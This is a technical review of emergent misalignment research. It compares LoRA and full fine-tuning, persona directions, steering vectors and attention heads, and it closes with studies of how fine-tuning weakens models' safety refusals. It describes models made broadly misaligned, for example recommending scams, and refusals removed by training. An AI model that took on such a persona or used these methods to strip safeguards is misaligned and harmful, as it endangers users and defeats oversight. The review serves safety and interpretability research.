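An adapter's rank limits the number of directions along which each matrix can change its output. Storage isn't the constraint, because by the estimate used earlier, even rank-one adapters on every matrix could store the 6,000 insecure-code examples. Those examples contain many kinds of flaw, such as database queries open to injection and files that anyone can read. Producing each flaw in the right place without changing the model's other behaviour plausibly takes many separate adjustments, whereas shifting the model towards writing like a careless or malicious author might take only one.

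The rank setting is also only a rough guide to how many directions a run uses. Awofeso and colleagues found that LoRA updates stay far below their nominal rank, and suggest that LoRA works well because this keeps its updates small and aligned with the structure the model learned in pretraining. If so, LoRA would favour existing traits even at high ranks.

### Does the trait exist before fine-tuning?

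The hypothesis depends on the model already having a misaligned trait, and the evidence for one is fairly good. Wang and colleagues found several "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o's activations, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar direction in the base model of Qwen2.5-32B, before any instruction training. It separated misaligned from aligned answers with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

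In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the source of such features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did.

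Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the trait is necessary. Nadaf gave an untouched 14-billion-weight Qwen model identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a dangerously reckless speaker and the other a careful one, and used the differences in its activations to define a small set of persona directions. Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice with LoRA and removed these directions from its activations on every pass. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

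But the model also stopped giving bad advice in the area it was trained on. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the procedure removed a misaligned trait or the ability to play any bad character. The experiment used only LoRA, so it doesn't show that full fine-tuning would rely on the same directions.

### Measuring movement along the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt computed their persona direction from models that LoRA had made misaligned, then used it to compare training methods.

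1. Sort the models' answers into misaligned and aligned ones.
2. Record the activations in the later layers for each group and average them.
3. Subtract the aligned average from the misaligned one and scale the result to length 1. This is the persona direction, P.
4. Run a fixed set of prompts through a fine-tuned model and its starting model. Subtract the average activations to get the shift, Δ, that training caused.
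5. Compute the cosine, (Δ · P) / ‖Δ‖. A positive value means that training moved the model towards misaligned answers, and a negative value means that it moved the model away.

On insecure code, the cosine was +0.17 for rank-one LoRA, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. These values are well beyond chance, since a random direction in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically gives a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. But they are still small. Even a cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the squared length of the shift lies along P.

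Drake and Eberstadt stress that the cosine changes sign. If full fine-tuning were simply LoRA at a very high rank, the cosine should fall towards zero as rank rises and stay there. The −0.10 comes from one seed, but the cosine was negative for all four seeds, with an average of −0.073.

The controls trained on secure code complicate this. The table gives results for the instruct model. The weight measure is how strongly the update projects onto P, as a multiple of a random baseline of the same size.

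| Method and data | Cosine of the activation shift with P | Weight update's projection onto P, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, insecure code | +0.11 | 3.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32, secure code | 0.00 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | −0.07 | 1.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | −0.07 | 1.5 |

(The LoRA cosines come from one seed. The other figures pool four.)

Full fine-tuning moved the model away from P by about the same amount whether the code was secure or insecure. The negative sign is therefore a general effect of full fine-tuning on these models, and is weak evidence of how they learned to write insecure code. It does not show that training built a special mechanism for insecure code, or that training avoided the trait because it was unnecessary. LoRA's effect did depend on the data, moving the model towards P only when the code was insecure.

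The comparison is also partly circular, because P comes from LoRA models and its estimate shares a checkpoint with the misaligned LoRA runs being compared. Full fine-tuning could have raised a different misaligned direction that this measure misses, although the low misalignment rate of the fully fine-tuned models makes that unlikely.

LoRA doesn't cause broad misalignment merely by wearing away the model's instruction training. Drake and Eberstadt obtained a second direction by subtracting the base model's activations from the instruct model's, then measured how far each run moved back towards the base. All four runs in the table did so almost equally, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, but only one became broadly misaligned.

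### Is the size of the update to blame?

Full fine-tuning usually moves the weights further than LoRA does. If LoRA spread misbehaviour only because its updates are small, then shrinking the updates in full fine-tuning should spread it too. Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty to the loss,

λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ is the current weights and θ₀ the original ones. They trained on insecure code at four strengths.

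| Penalty λ | Misaligned share of all answers | Insecure-code score | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Misalignment stayed rare, and Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update matters more than its size. But the models trained with the two strongest penalties are a weak test of this, because they did not learn to write insecure code, so there was little pressure on them to use the trait as a shortcut. The most useful comparison is at λ = 0.0001, where the model scored 1.1% on insecure code, close to the 1.4% of the rank-one LoRA model, but gave misaligned answers 0.75% of the time, against 10.4% for LoRA. The insecure-code score is noisy, and the experiment had one seed per penalty strength and no secure-code control.

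### Did full fine-tuning pass through a misaligned phase?

The models' answers at successive checkpoints showed no sign that full fine-tuning had strengthened the trait early and suppressed it later. Drake and Eberstadt also looked for such a phase in the weights. They kept only the strongest R directions of the full update and measured the cosine with P again. It was −0.12 with one direction and −0.08 with 32, compared with +0.14 for a rank-32 LoRA model on the same prompts. Removing the weaker parts of the update never revealed a movement towards misalignment.

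This is good evidence that full fine-tuning did not use the trait in this model, but weaker evidence of what it did instead. The insecure-code score rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67, which Drake and Eberstadt interpret as the model starting to build a dedicated skill. But the score also rose during training on secure code, reaching 17.2% at one checkpoint.

### Does turning up the trait lower the loss?

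If the trait is a shortcut, moving along P should make the training answers more likely. Drake and Eberstadt shifted the instruct model's activations slightly towards P and measured how fast the loss changed. On insecure code the slope was −0.52, compared with about zero along a random direction. After full fine-tuning the slope on insecure code was −0.004, so strengthening the trait further would barely have lowered the loss.

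However, the slope on secure code was −0.37, so moving in the misaligned direction also helped the model predict harmless code, about 70% as much as it helped with insecure code. Yet LoRA training on secure code did not move the model along P. A favourable slope at the start of training is therefore not enough to explain why training strengthens the trait.

Blocking the shortcut is a more direct test. Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 LoRA on insecure code while removing P from the activations on every pass, then tested the model without the block. Of its coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the control. The hypothesis predicts this, since a model that cannot use the trait has to learn the task another way. The experiment used only one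 seed, and the reduction in misalignment was partial.

Describing the insecure code in the training prompts as a requested security exercise also prevented the spread, reducing misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% of all answers. This fits the hypothesis, because assuming a malicious author is less useful when the flaws have an innocent reason. But the model trained on these prompts wrote less insecure code, about 10% compared with 28%, so it may simply have learned less of the task.

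### Where the hypothesis runs into trouble

A limit on rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for misbehaviour to spread. Misbehaviour also spread after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and, in GPT-4o, on insecure code. Low-rank LoRA on insecure code, however, left the 7- and 14-billion-weight Qwen models almost unaffected. Drake and Eberstadt found that P did not lower the insecure-code loss in the 7-billion-weight model, which may explain why that model was almost unaffected, but not why the larger one was too.

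If the model uses the trait to learn the task, misalignment should grow while the task loss is falling. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, LoRA models became detectably misaligned only after learning most of the insecure-code task, though a small early rise could have gone undetected.

Surprisingly, steering a model away from the trait during training made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice and subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from its activations on every training pass. Averaged over three seeds, this raised the misalignment rate from 24% to 50% of all answers. Subtracting a random direction instead gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

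Their explanation is that the optimiser compensated for the subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the medical data takes a reading of +2 along the persona direction. If the trainer subtracts 4 on every pass, the weights have to supply +6 to reach +2. At test time nothing is subtracted, so the reading is +6.

Nadaf points out that this differs from projecting the direction out, which deletes whatever the model writes along it. Under projection, writing more along the direction does not lower the loss, so training does not strengthen it. This may explain why projection reduced misalignment in both LoRA experiments while steering increased it under full fine-tuning. The experiments also differed in training data and model size, so the training method may not be the cause.

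The random control shows that the increase from steering is specific to the persona direction, so full fine-tuning on medical advice seems to use the trait even though it has plenty of capacity.

Drake and Eberstadt also steered towards the direction while fully fine-tuning on insecure code, and this produced no misalignment. They take this to mean that pushing a model along one direction can't install the behaviour. But by the same compensation argument, we would expect no effect or a protective one anyway, because steering towards the trait during training means the weights need to contribute less of it.

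### Distance combined with capacity

To explain the medical result, Drake and Eberstadt propose that the spread of misbehaviour depends on both the method's capacity and how far the training task lies from the misaligned trait in the model's representations. A task close to the trait spreads misbehaviour under any method, because fitting it moves the model into the misaligned region. A distant task spreads it only when the method has too little capacity to learn the task separately.

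| Task | Low-rank LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (far from the trait) | spreads (3.4% of all answers) | stays narrow (0.3%) |
| Bad medical advice (close to the trait) | should spread (not measured) | spreads (about 22%) |

Sports advice was the most openly harmful of the datasets but spread misbehaviour less than medical or financial advice did, so how harmful the data looks cannot serve as a proxy for distance. Drake and Eberstadt tried to measure distance directly, but the interval for the difference between medical advice and code ran from 0.0002 to 0.036, which barely excluded zero. They rely instead on the slope of the loss along the persona direction in each fully fine-tuned model. Its size was 0.004 for code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for financial and 0.150 for medical advice, which ranks the datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates. This evidence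 is only four points from one seed each, and the slope can be measured only after training, when it may reflect the misalignment instead of predicting it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer better evidence that some kind of distance matters. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Across the advice datasets they rewrote as code, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the originals.

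Li and colleagues measure distance from the training data to the test prompt, while Drake and Eberstadt measure it from the task to the trait. Li and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning amplifies a single persona. In one model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. When a system prompt told a model to act evil, its harmfulness did not depend on distance, which suggests that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a character.

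Drake and Eberstadt partly agree. After correcting for the uneven spread of activations, they found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the code and medical directions, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs of datasets. They describe the directions as partly shared but different for each kind of data.

The distance-and-capacity account is easy to stretch. To explain why insecure code misaligned GPT-4o under full fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code lies closer to the trait in that model, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. Several results would count against it:

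- Full fine-tuning fails to spread misalignment from insecure code rewritten as advice, although the rewriting brings the data closer to the trait.
- A distance measured before training fails to predict which new open models full fine-tuning on insecure code will misalign.
- High-rank adapters, with the learning rate tuned at each rank, spread misbehaviour as much as low-rank ones.

### Is the general solution just easier to learn?

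Soligo, Turner and colleagues have a rival explanation that doesn't depend on the fine-tuning method. They argue that training settles on "be harmful everywhere" because it fits narrow harmful data better than "be harmful only on this topic".

Testing this required a model that had learned only the narrow behaviour, which proved hard to make. A 48-layer model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other topics did not solve the problem. Diluting the bad advice to one part in twelve stopped the spread, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

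They succeeded by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other topics

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original chat model's. With a large β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller β, some models looked safe but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters, so the penalty had only hidden their general misalignment.

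They built narrow and general versions in three ways: a trained vector added to the activations, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each in one middle layer. They compared them on three measures.

- Efficiency: they rescaled each solution to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size.
- Robustness: they mixed random noise into the trained parameters. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
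- Stability: they removed the KL term and continued training. The narrow models became broadly misaligned.

A model that misbehaves everywhere predicts bad medical answers better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions, which is odd. One of the researchers suggests that this is because the narrow model has to detect medical questions, and the loss heavily penalises occasional misses. A reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. The researchers have not settled whether the explanation is right.

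This account explains why misbehaviour spreads from bad medical advice under both methods. It fits less well with the insecure code result in Qwen2.5-32B, where full fine-tuning found a solution that did not spread. All three set-ups in the experiment were limited to at most 32 directions in one layer, so the experiment can't show that the general solution would still be favoured under full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt treat their account as a refinement of this one, in which the general solution is more efficient only for some combinations of task and method.

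One result from Soligo, Turner and colleagues favours the limited-capacity hypothesis. Adapters trained repeatedly on a few examples stayed narrow, and higher-rank adapters could be trained on more examples while staying narrow. The limit was about 4 examples at rank 1 and between 15 and 25 at rank 32. Perhaps an adapter learns the examples individually until it runs out of capacity. But these narrow models gave bad medical advice much less often, so they may just have learned less.

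### Simple features and familiar features

LoRA might also favour existing traits for a reason other than its limited capacity. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) builds on an earlier suggestion that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise enough. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) reports that full fine-tuning strongly favours simple features, whatever the task, while LoRA consistently favours features that were already common in the pretraining data, a tendency the paper calls a similarity bias.

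If villains are a familiar pattern from pretraining, a similarity bias would lead LoRA to use them, as Drake and Eberstadt observed. Full fine-tuning's preference for simple features explains the results less well. If general harmfulness is the simplest way to fit harmful data, full fine-tuning should find it, and with medical advice it does. The preference would explain the insecure-code result only if writing flawed code were simpler for Qwen2.5-32B than becoming harmful in general. The paper's finding concerns features in general, and nobody appears to have tested it on emergent misalignment.

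Training narrow and general solutions on insecure code, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, would help distinguish these explanations. If the limited-capacity hypothesis is right, the general solution should have a lower loss than the narrow one at low rank, but not under full fine-tuning. If Soligo, Turner and colleagues are right that the method doesn't matter, the general solution should have the lower loss in both cases. If LoRA has a similarity bias, it should settle on the general solution even where a narrow one of the same rank fits the data better.

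## What can a rank-one adapter reveal about misalignment?

Researchers studying how misalignment works inside a model sometimes restrict the adapter's rank. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's billions of weights, whereas a rank-one adapter makes a change simple enough to plot. Several groups have used very small adapters to make models misaligned, then looked for the same structure in models trained with fewer restrictions. The restriction itself may produce the simplicity they find.

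### One number per token

A rank-one adapter consists of two vectors, a and b. For an incoming vector x, the adapted matrix gives

Wx + γ(a · x)b

The product a · x is a single number. If a = (1, 0, 2) and x = (3, 5, −1), then a · x = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, so with a scaling factor of 2 the adapter adds 2b. For another token with x = (0, 5, 3), a · x = 6 and the adapter adds 12b. If a token's vector is at right angles to a, the product is 0 and the adapter adds nothing.

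Researchers can plot this number over a text to see which tokens activate the adapter, scale it up to strengthen the effect, or set it to zero. If the adapter is on the last matrix of an MLP module, b lies in the same space as the activations that pass between layers, so researchers can compare it directly with a persona direction.

The numbers a higher-rank adapter computes are harder to interpret. A rank-32 adapter computes 32 numbers per token, but multiplying B by an invertible 32 × 32 matrix and A by its inverse can change all of them without changing BA, so the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. At rank one, the only such change is moving a constant factor between a and b.

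Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tried this kind of inspection on a harmless skill, reasoning. They trained a rank-one adapter on each of the seven attention and MLP matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 448 in total, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three reasoning benchmarks.

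For each adapter, Ward and colleagues collected the tokens for which it produced the largest numbers and asked a language model what they had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in maths. But the language model judged only 22% of the adapters to respond cleanly to one thing, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. Adding the adapters' directions to the model's activations gave inconclusive results, with noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength.

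### Nine adapters and a shared direction

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group studied a Qwen2.5-14B model with nine rank-one adapters. From the number that each adapter computes, they concluded that six contribute to misalignment in general and two only to misalignment on the training topic, which leaves one in neither category. This suggests that general and topic-specific misalignment are partly separate inside the update, at least in this model.

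They also studied a much less restricted model, with rank-32 adapters on all 336 attention and MLP matrices, which gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. They computed its misalignment direction in the same way as the persona direction described earlier. Removing this direction from other models' activations also suppressed misalignment, including in models trained on different data or with different adapters. Directions from separate models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and the group concluded that different fine-tunes converge on one representation of misalignment.

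Nadaf found similar convergence in the group's published adapters for bad medical, financial and sports advice. The three models' activation shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how closely they lined up, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Training on bad financial advice also raised the model's preference for misaligned answers to medical questions, and training on bad medical advice had a similar but weaker effect on financial questions.

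All three of those datasets consist of harmful advice in a question-and-answer format. Li and colleagues tested other datasets and found that the convergence depends heavily on format. The direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from unpopular aesthetic preferences in a similar chat format. When they rewrote the aesthetic data as code with the same content, the cosine fell to −0.12. The direction from medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the original version.

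Removing an insecure-code direction from Li and colleagues' medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. The direction also did not consistently predict how small changes in a prompt affect the answers. When Li and colleagues appended random tokens to the eight standard questions, the correlation between the direction and the harmfulness of the answers ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across three models.

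The high cosines may exaggerate the similarity even among the advice datasets. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the uneven spread of activations, the cosine between their financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. For comparison, insecure-code directions from different seeds had corrected cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The removal experiments are better evidence of a shared direction because they don't depend on cosines, but that evidence is strongest for models trained on similar kinds of data.

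### Training a single layer

Restricting training to one layer is another way to make a small update. Pepe and Tipirneni (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the original insecure-code data, with adapters in one of its 64 layers at a time. They tried layers 21, 31, 41 and 51 at ranks 4 and 32. Misalignment was strong at layers 21 and 41, moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. Every adapter also made the model less coherent, and at layer 21 the model often wrote unrequested code.

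Pepe and Tipirneni then tried to replace each rank-32 adapter with a steering vector, a fixed vector that is added to the activations of every token:

1. Run two stanzas of a poem through the original and fine-tuned models, and record the difference in activations at the trained layer for each token.
2. Compare the differences with one another, and keep those that agree with the rest more than average.
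3. Average the ones that remain.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the original model's activations at that layer.

The steered models gave misaligned answers in the same style as the fine-tuned ones, for example by recommending scams to a user who wanted quick money. But the vectors had to be multiplied by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. At strengths that matched the adapter's misalignment, the steered models were less coherent than the fine-tuned ones. The vector from layer 51 produced no misalignment. Pepe and Tipirneni conclude that one vector at one layer captures only part of the effect. They based this mainly on plots of the scores, so it is unclear how much of the effect is missing.

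A steering vector is even more restricted than a rank-one adapter, because it adds the same vector to the activations at every token. Yet very little training can produce a harmful one. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky optimised a vector to make a model write one piece of harmful code, and the vector also made the model more likely to answer unrelated questions harmfully. This shows that the model already has directions that produce broad harm when added to its activations, though ordinary training might not use them.

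Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a case in which an adapter used roughly one direction even though its rank allowed more. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options, then checked whether it could describe itself as a risk-taker. They put a rank-64 adapter on one MLP matrix in one layer and compared the vectors it added to 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors pointed along the same line. The adapter could have used 64 directions, so the rank limit doesn't explain this result.

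Restricting the adapter to one layer could still matter. On two of the other tasks, adapters in every layer failed almost completely to generalise in this way, while a single-layer adapter succeeded on one and partly succeeded on the other. Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly with different seeds, and on one task the resulting vectors had low similarity. Quite different directions can therefore have much the same effect, so finding one that works does not show that another fine-tuned model uses it.

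### Is the change sudden, and can it be undone?

A rank-one adapter has only two vectors, so researchers can follow them during training. Turner and colleagues reported that misalignment appeared abruptly and that the adapter's direction rotated abruptly at the same time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also describes this. Such a rotation would be useful as an early warning.

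Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with the group's single rank-one adapter (alpha = 256) and with rank-32 adapters on all target modules. They wrote 6,000 safe answers to match the risky financial answers in the group's dataset. They then trained each model in three phases of about 700 steps, in the order risky-safe-risky or safe-risky-safe. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

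To measure rotation, they took the adapter vector v at step t, along with the same vector five steps earlier and five steps later, and calculated

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

A value of −1 means that the vector is moving in a straight line, and +1 means that it has reversed direction. In the single-adapter model, the value spiked at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. The value did not spike in later phases, even when training returned to risky data. Instead, it oscillated more and more, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

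This is a reason to doubt the rotation as a warning sign, but it is not conclusive. The spike occurred in the rank-one model, while Rao and colleagues compare it with a misalignment curve from the rank-32 model. The rank-one recipe also changes only one matrix, so the two models may not have become misaligned at the same time.

Rao and colleagues' results on reversal are clearer. The lasting protection that a little safe training seemed to give was largely a side effect of answer length. In both set-ups, misalignment fell sharply within five steps of safe training, which used only 40 examples, and a second risky phase did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the experiment was repeated with safe and risky answers of about the same length, the second risky phase made the model misaligned again.

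Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied. They reproduced the misalignment with both recipes, so their evidence mostly counts against claims about how suddenly it appears and how permanently it can be reversed. Since the two recipes behaved similarly, the fragility does not seem peculiar to rank one, though Rao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning.

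### Do different fine-tunes use the same attention heads?

Models could share a misalignment direction but produce it in different places. An attention module has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether separately trained models rely on the same heads. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports advice data, using rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices.

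For each model, they computed a misalignment direction at one middle layer. They then replaced the output of one head in the original model with the fine-tuned model's version and measured how far this moved the original model's activations along that direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the five with the largest effect. Three of those five were the same in all three models. If each set of five were chosen at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.001 heads.

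Haseeb and Tahir then did the reverse, replacing the five heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with five other heads from the same layers and averaged the results over ten random sets. Each rate is a share of all 144 answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
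|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment from the financial and sports models, but only about 40% from the medical one. Coherence did not fall. Copying the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another restored, on average, 59 to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned over aligned answers, depending on the pair. The heads therefore seem to do a similar job in each model.

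The same heads might matter in any fine-tuned model, misaligned or not. To check, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice, and that model's preference barely changed. This suggests the heads don't matter equally in every fine-tuned model, but the test covered only ten prompts and the main experiment only nine. All three misaligned models also started from the same weights and were trained on the same kind of advice. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on insecure code might use different heads.

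A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so the experiment shows where misalignment passes through the model but doesn't identify which weights training changed to cause it. Haseeb and Tahir did not test a fully fine-tuned model, where many more weights could contribute.

### Does the one-direction picture survive full fine-tuning?

A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of a single vector, b. If a model has only one such adapter, removing b from the adapter's output undoes all of its training, whatever the model learned. The finding that one direction controls misalignment in such a model is therefore partly a result of the experimental setup. Models that could have used many directions give better evidence that misalignment depends on one, and researchers can test them by removing that direction or repeating the experiment at higher rank.

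The checks at higher rank give mixed results. Soligo, Turner and colleagues suppressed misalignment in rank-32 models by removing one direction. Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions from a finished LoRA model while it generated answers, which reduced its misalignment by only 36% (interval 17 to 52%). Removing random directions had no effect. Removing the persona directions throughout training, as described earlier, prevented misalignment completely.

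Editing the weights of higher-rank models worked even less well. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the updates of the three published models, but this did not selectively reduce misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of the size of the update. A researcher can delete the relevant part of a rank-one adapter's update by setting one number to zero, but these rank-32 updates had no equally obvious part to delete.

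Drake and Eberstadt ran the most direct test on a fully fine-tuned model, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that they had trained on bad medical advice. They chose it because the version trained on insecure code had almost no misalignment to remove. Each condition had 800 answers.

| What they removed from the activations | Misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% |
| A random direction | about 22% |
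| The model's own direction, in the most effective layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own direction, in all layers | 3.1%, with less coherent answers |

One direction therefore accounts for about half of the misalignment in this model, and possibly more, although the loss of coherence makes the last figure hard to interpret. Limited rank cannot explain this, because the model was fully fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues also used full fine-tuning, so the "toxic persona" feature they found in GPT-4o is similar evidence.

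Drake and Eberstadt also tried removing a direction taken from insecure-code LoRA models, but this did not reduce the medical model's misalignment. The difference in training data may explain this, since Li and colleagues found that a direction from insecure code can also fail on a medical model. The result therefore doesn't establish that LoRA and full fine-tuning use different directions.

The medical model's weights are less simple than its activations. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest R directions of the full update. Misalignment rose steadily as they increased R, up to 256, until it was close to the full model's rate. The effect was therefore spread over many directions in the weights, unlike in a rank-one adapter. (The same test on insecure code was inconclusive because the small rise in misalignment also appeared with secure code.) The activations can still be simple because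 many separate weight changes can push them along the same line. A rank-one adapter may therefore be a fair guide to which direction matters in the activations but a poor guide to how full fine-tuning produces it.

No published study appears to have trained copies of one model on the same medical data at rank one, at rank 32 and with full fine-tuning, then removed each copy's misalignment direction from all three. If removing the rank-one direction eliminated misalignment in the rank-one model but left the fully fine-tuned model unchanged, the direction would be largely a product of the rank-one restriction. Repeating each method with several seeds would show how much the directions vary between runs of the same method.

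## Does fine-tuning weaken safety training equally under both methods?

Both LoRA and full fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals. Most studies of this effect use only one of the two methods, so there is no good estimate of which weakens refusals more. There is better evidence on adding safety training to a model, where LoRA tends to preserve more of the model's other abilities.

### Early evidence from 2023

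The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, whose main experiments on the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat used full fine-tuning. The paper also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI controls the training there, so those results aren't evidence about either method. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an answer GPT-4 judged harmful, before and after one epoch of fine-tuning on harmless data.

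| Harmless training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat, full fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0.0% → 18.8% | not tested |

A small amount of openly harmful training data raised the rate far more, to about 80% for Llama and 90% for GPT-3.5. Stronger training also tended to weaken refusals more, even on harmless data, so a comparison of methods has to account for training strength. Adding refusal examples to the Alpaca data helped, but GPT-3.5's rate still ended at 20 to 22%, well above its starting point.

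*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) lists this paper among several that together found the damage under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, who proposed SaLoRA, also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch, which allows a rough comparison. After LoRA, 24% or 32% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, depending on the rank, compared with 16.1% in the full fine-tuning experiment. LoRA looks worse, but the two groups used different harmful requests, judges and training strengths.

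### LoRA studies disagree about harmless data

Studies that use only LoRA disagree on whether training on harmless data weakens refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the two 8-billion-weight models ended training about as harmful as they began. The 4-billion-weight Qwen model became less harmful, and only the smallest Llama became more harmful on average. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA training on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. If LoRA's effect on refusals depends on the model, the data and the judge, then comparing a LoRA result from one study with a full fine-tuning result from another can't show whether the methods differ.

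LoRA studies agree more about the effects of training on harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after light LoRA training of this kind, attacks on Gemma-2-2B succeeded more than 70% of the time on three benchmarks, and attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 72 to 79% of the time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, set out to compare how different fine-tuning methods remove and restore safety training, but full fine-tuning is not among them. They tested six methods:

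- LoRA;
- QLoRA, which runs LoRA on a model stored at 4-bit precision;
- AdaLoRA;
- IA3, which trains only vectors that rescale the model's activations;
- DPO and ORPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers.

DPO and ORPO are training objectives, so in principle they work with any method of updating the weights, but Zhang and colleagues applied both through adapters. Their results therefore compare types of adapter and types of objective.

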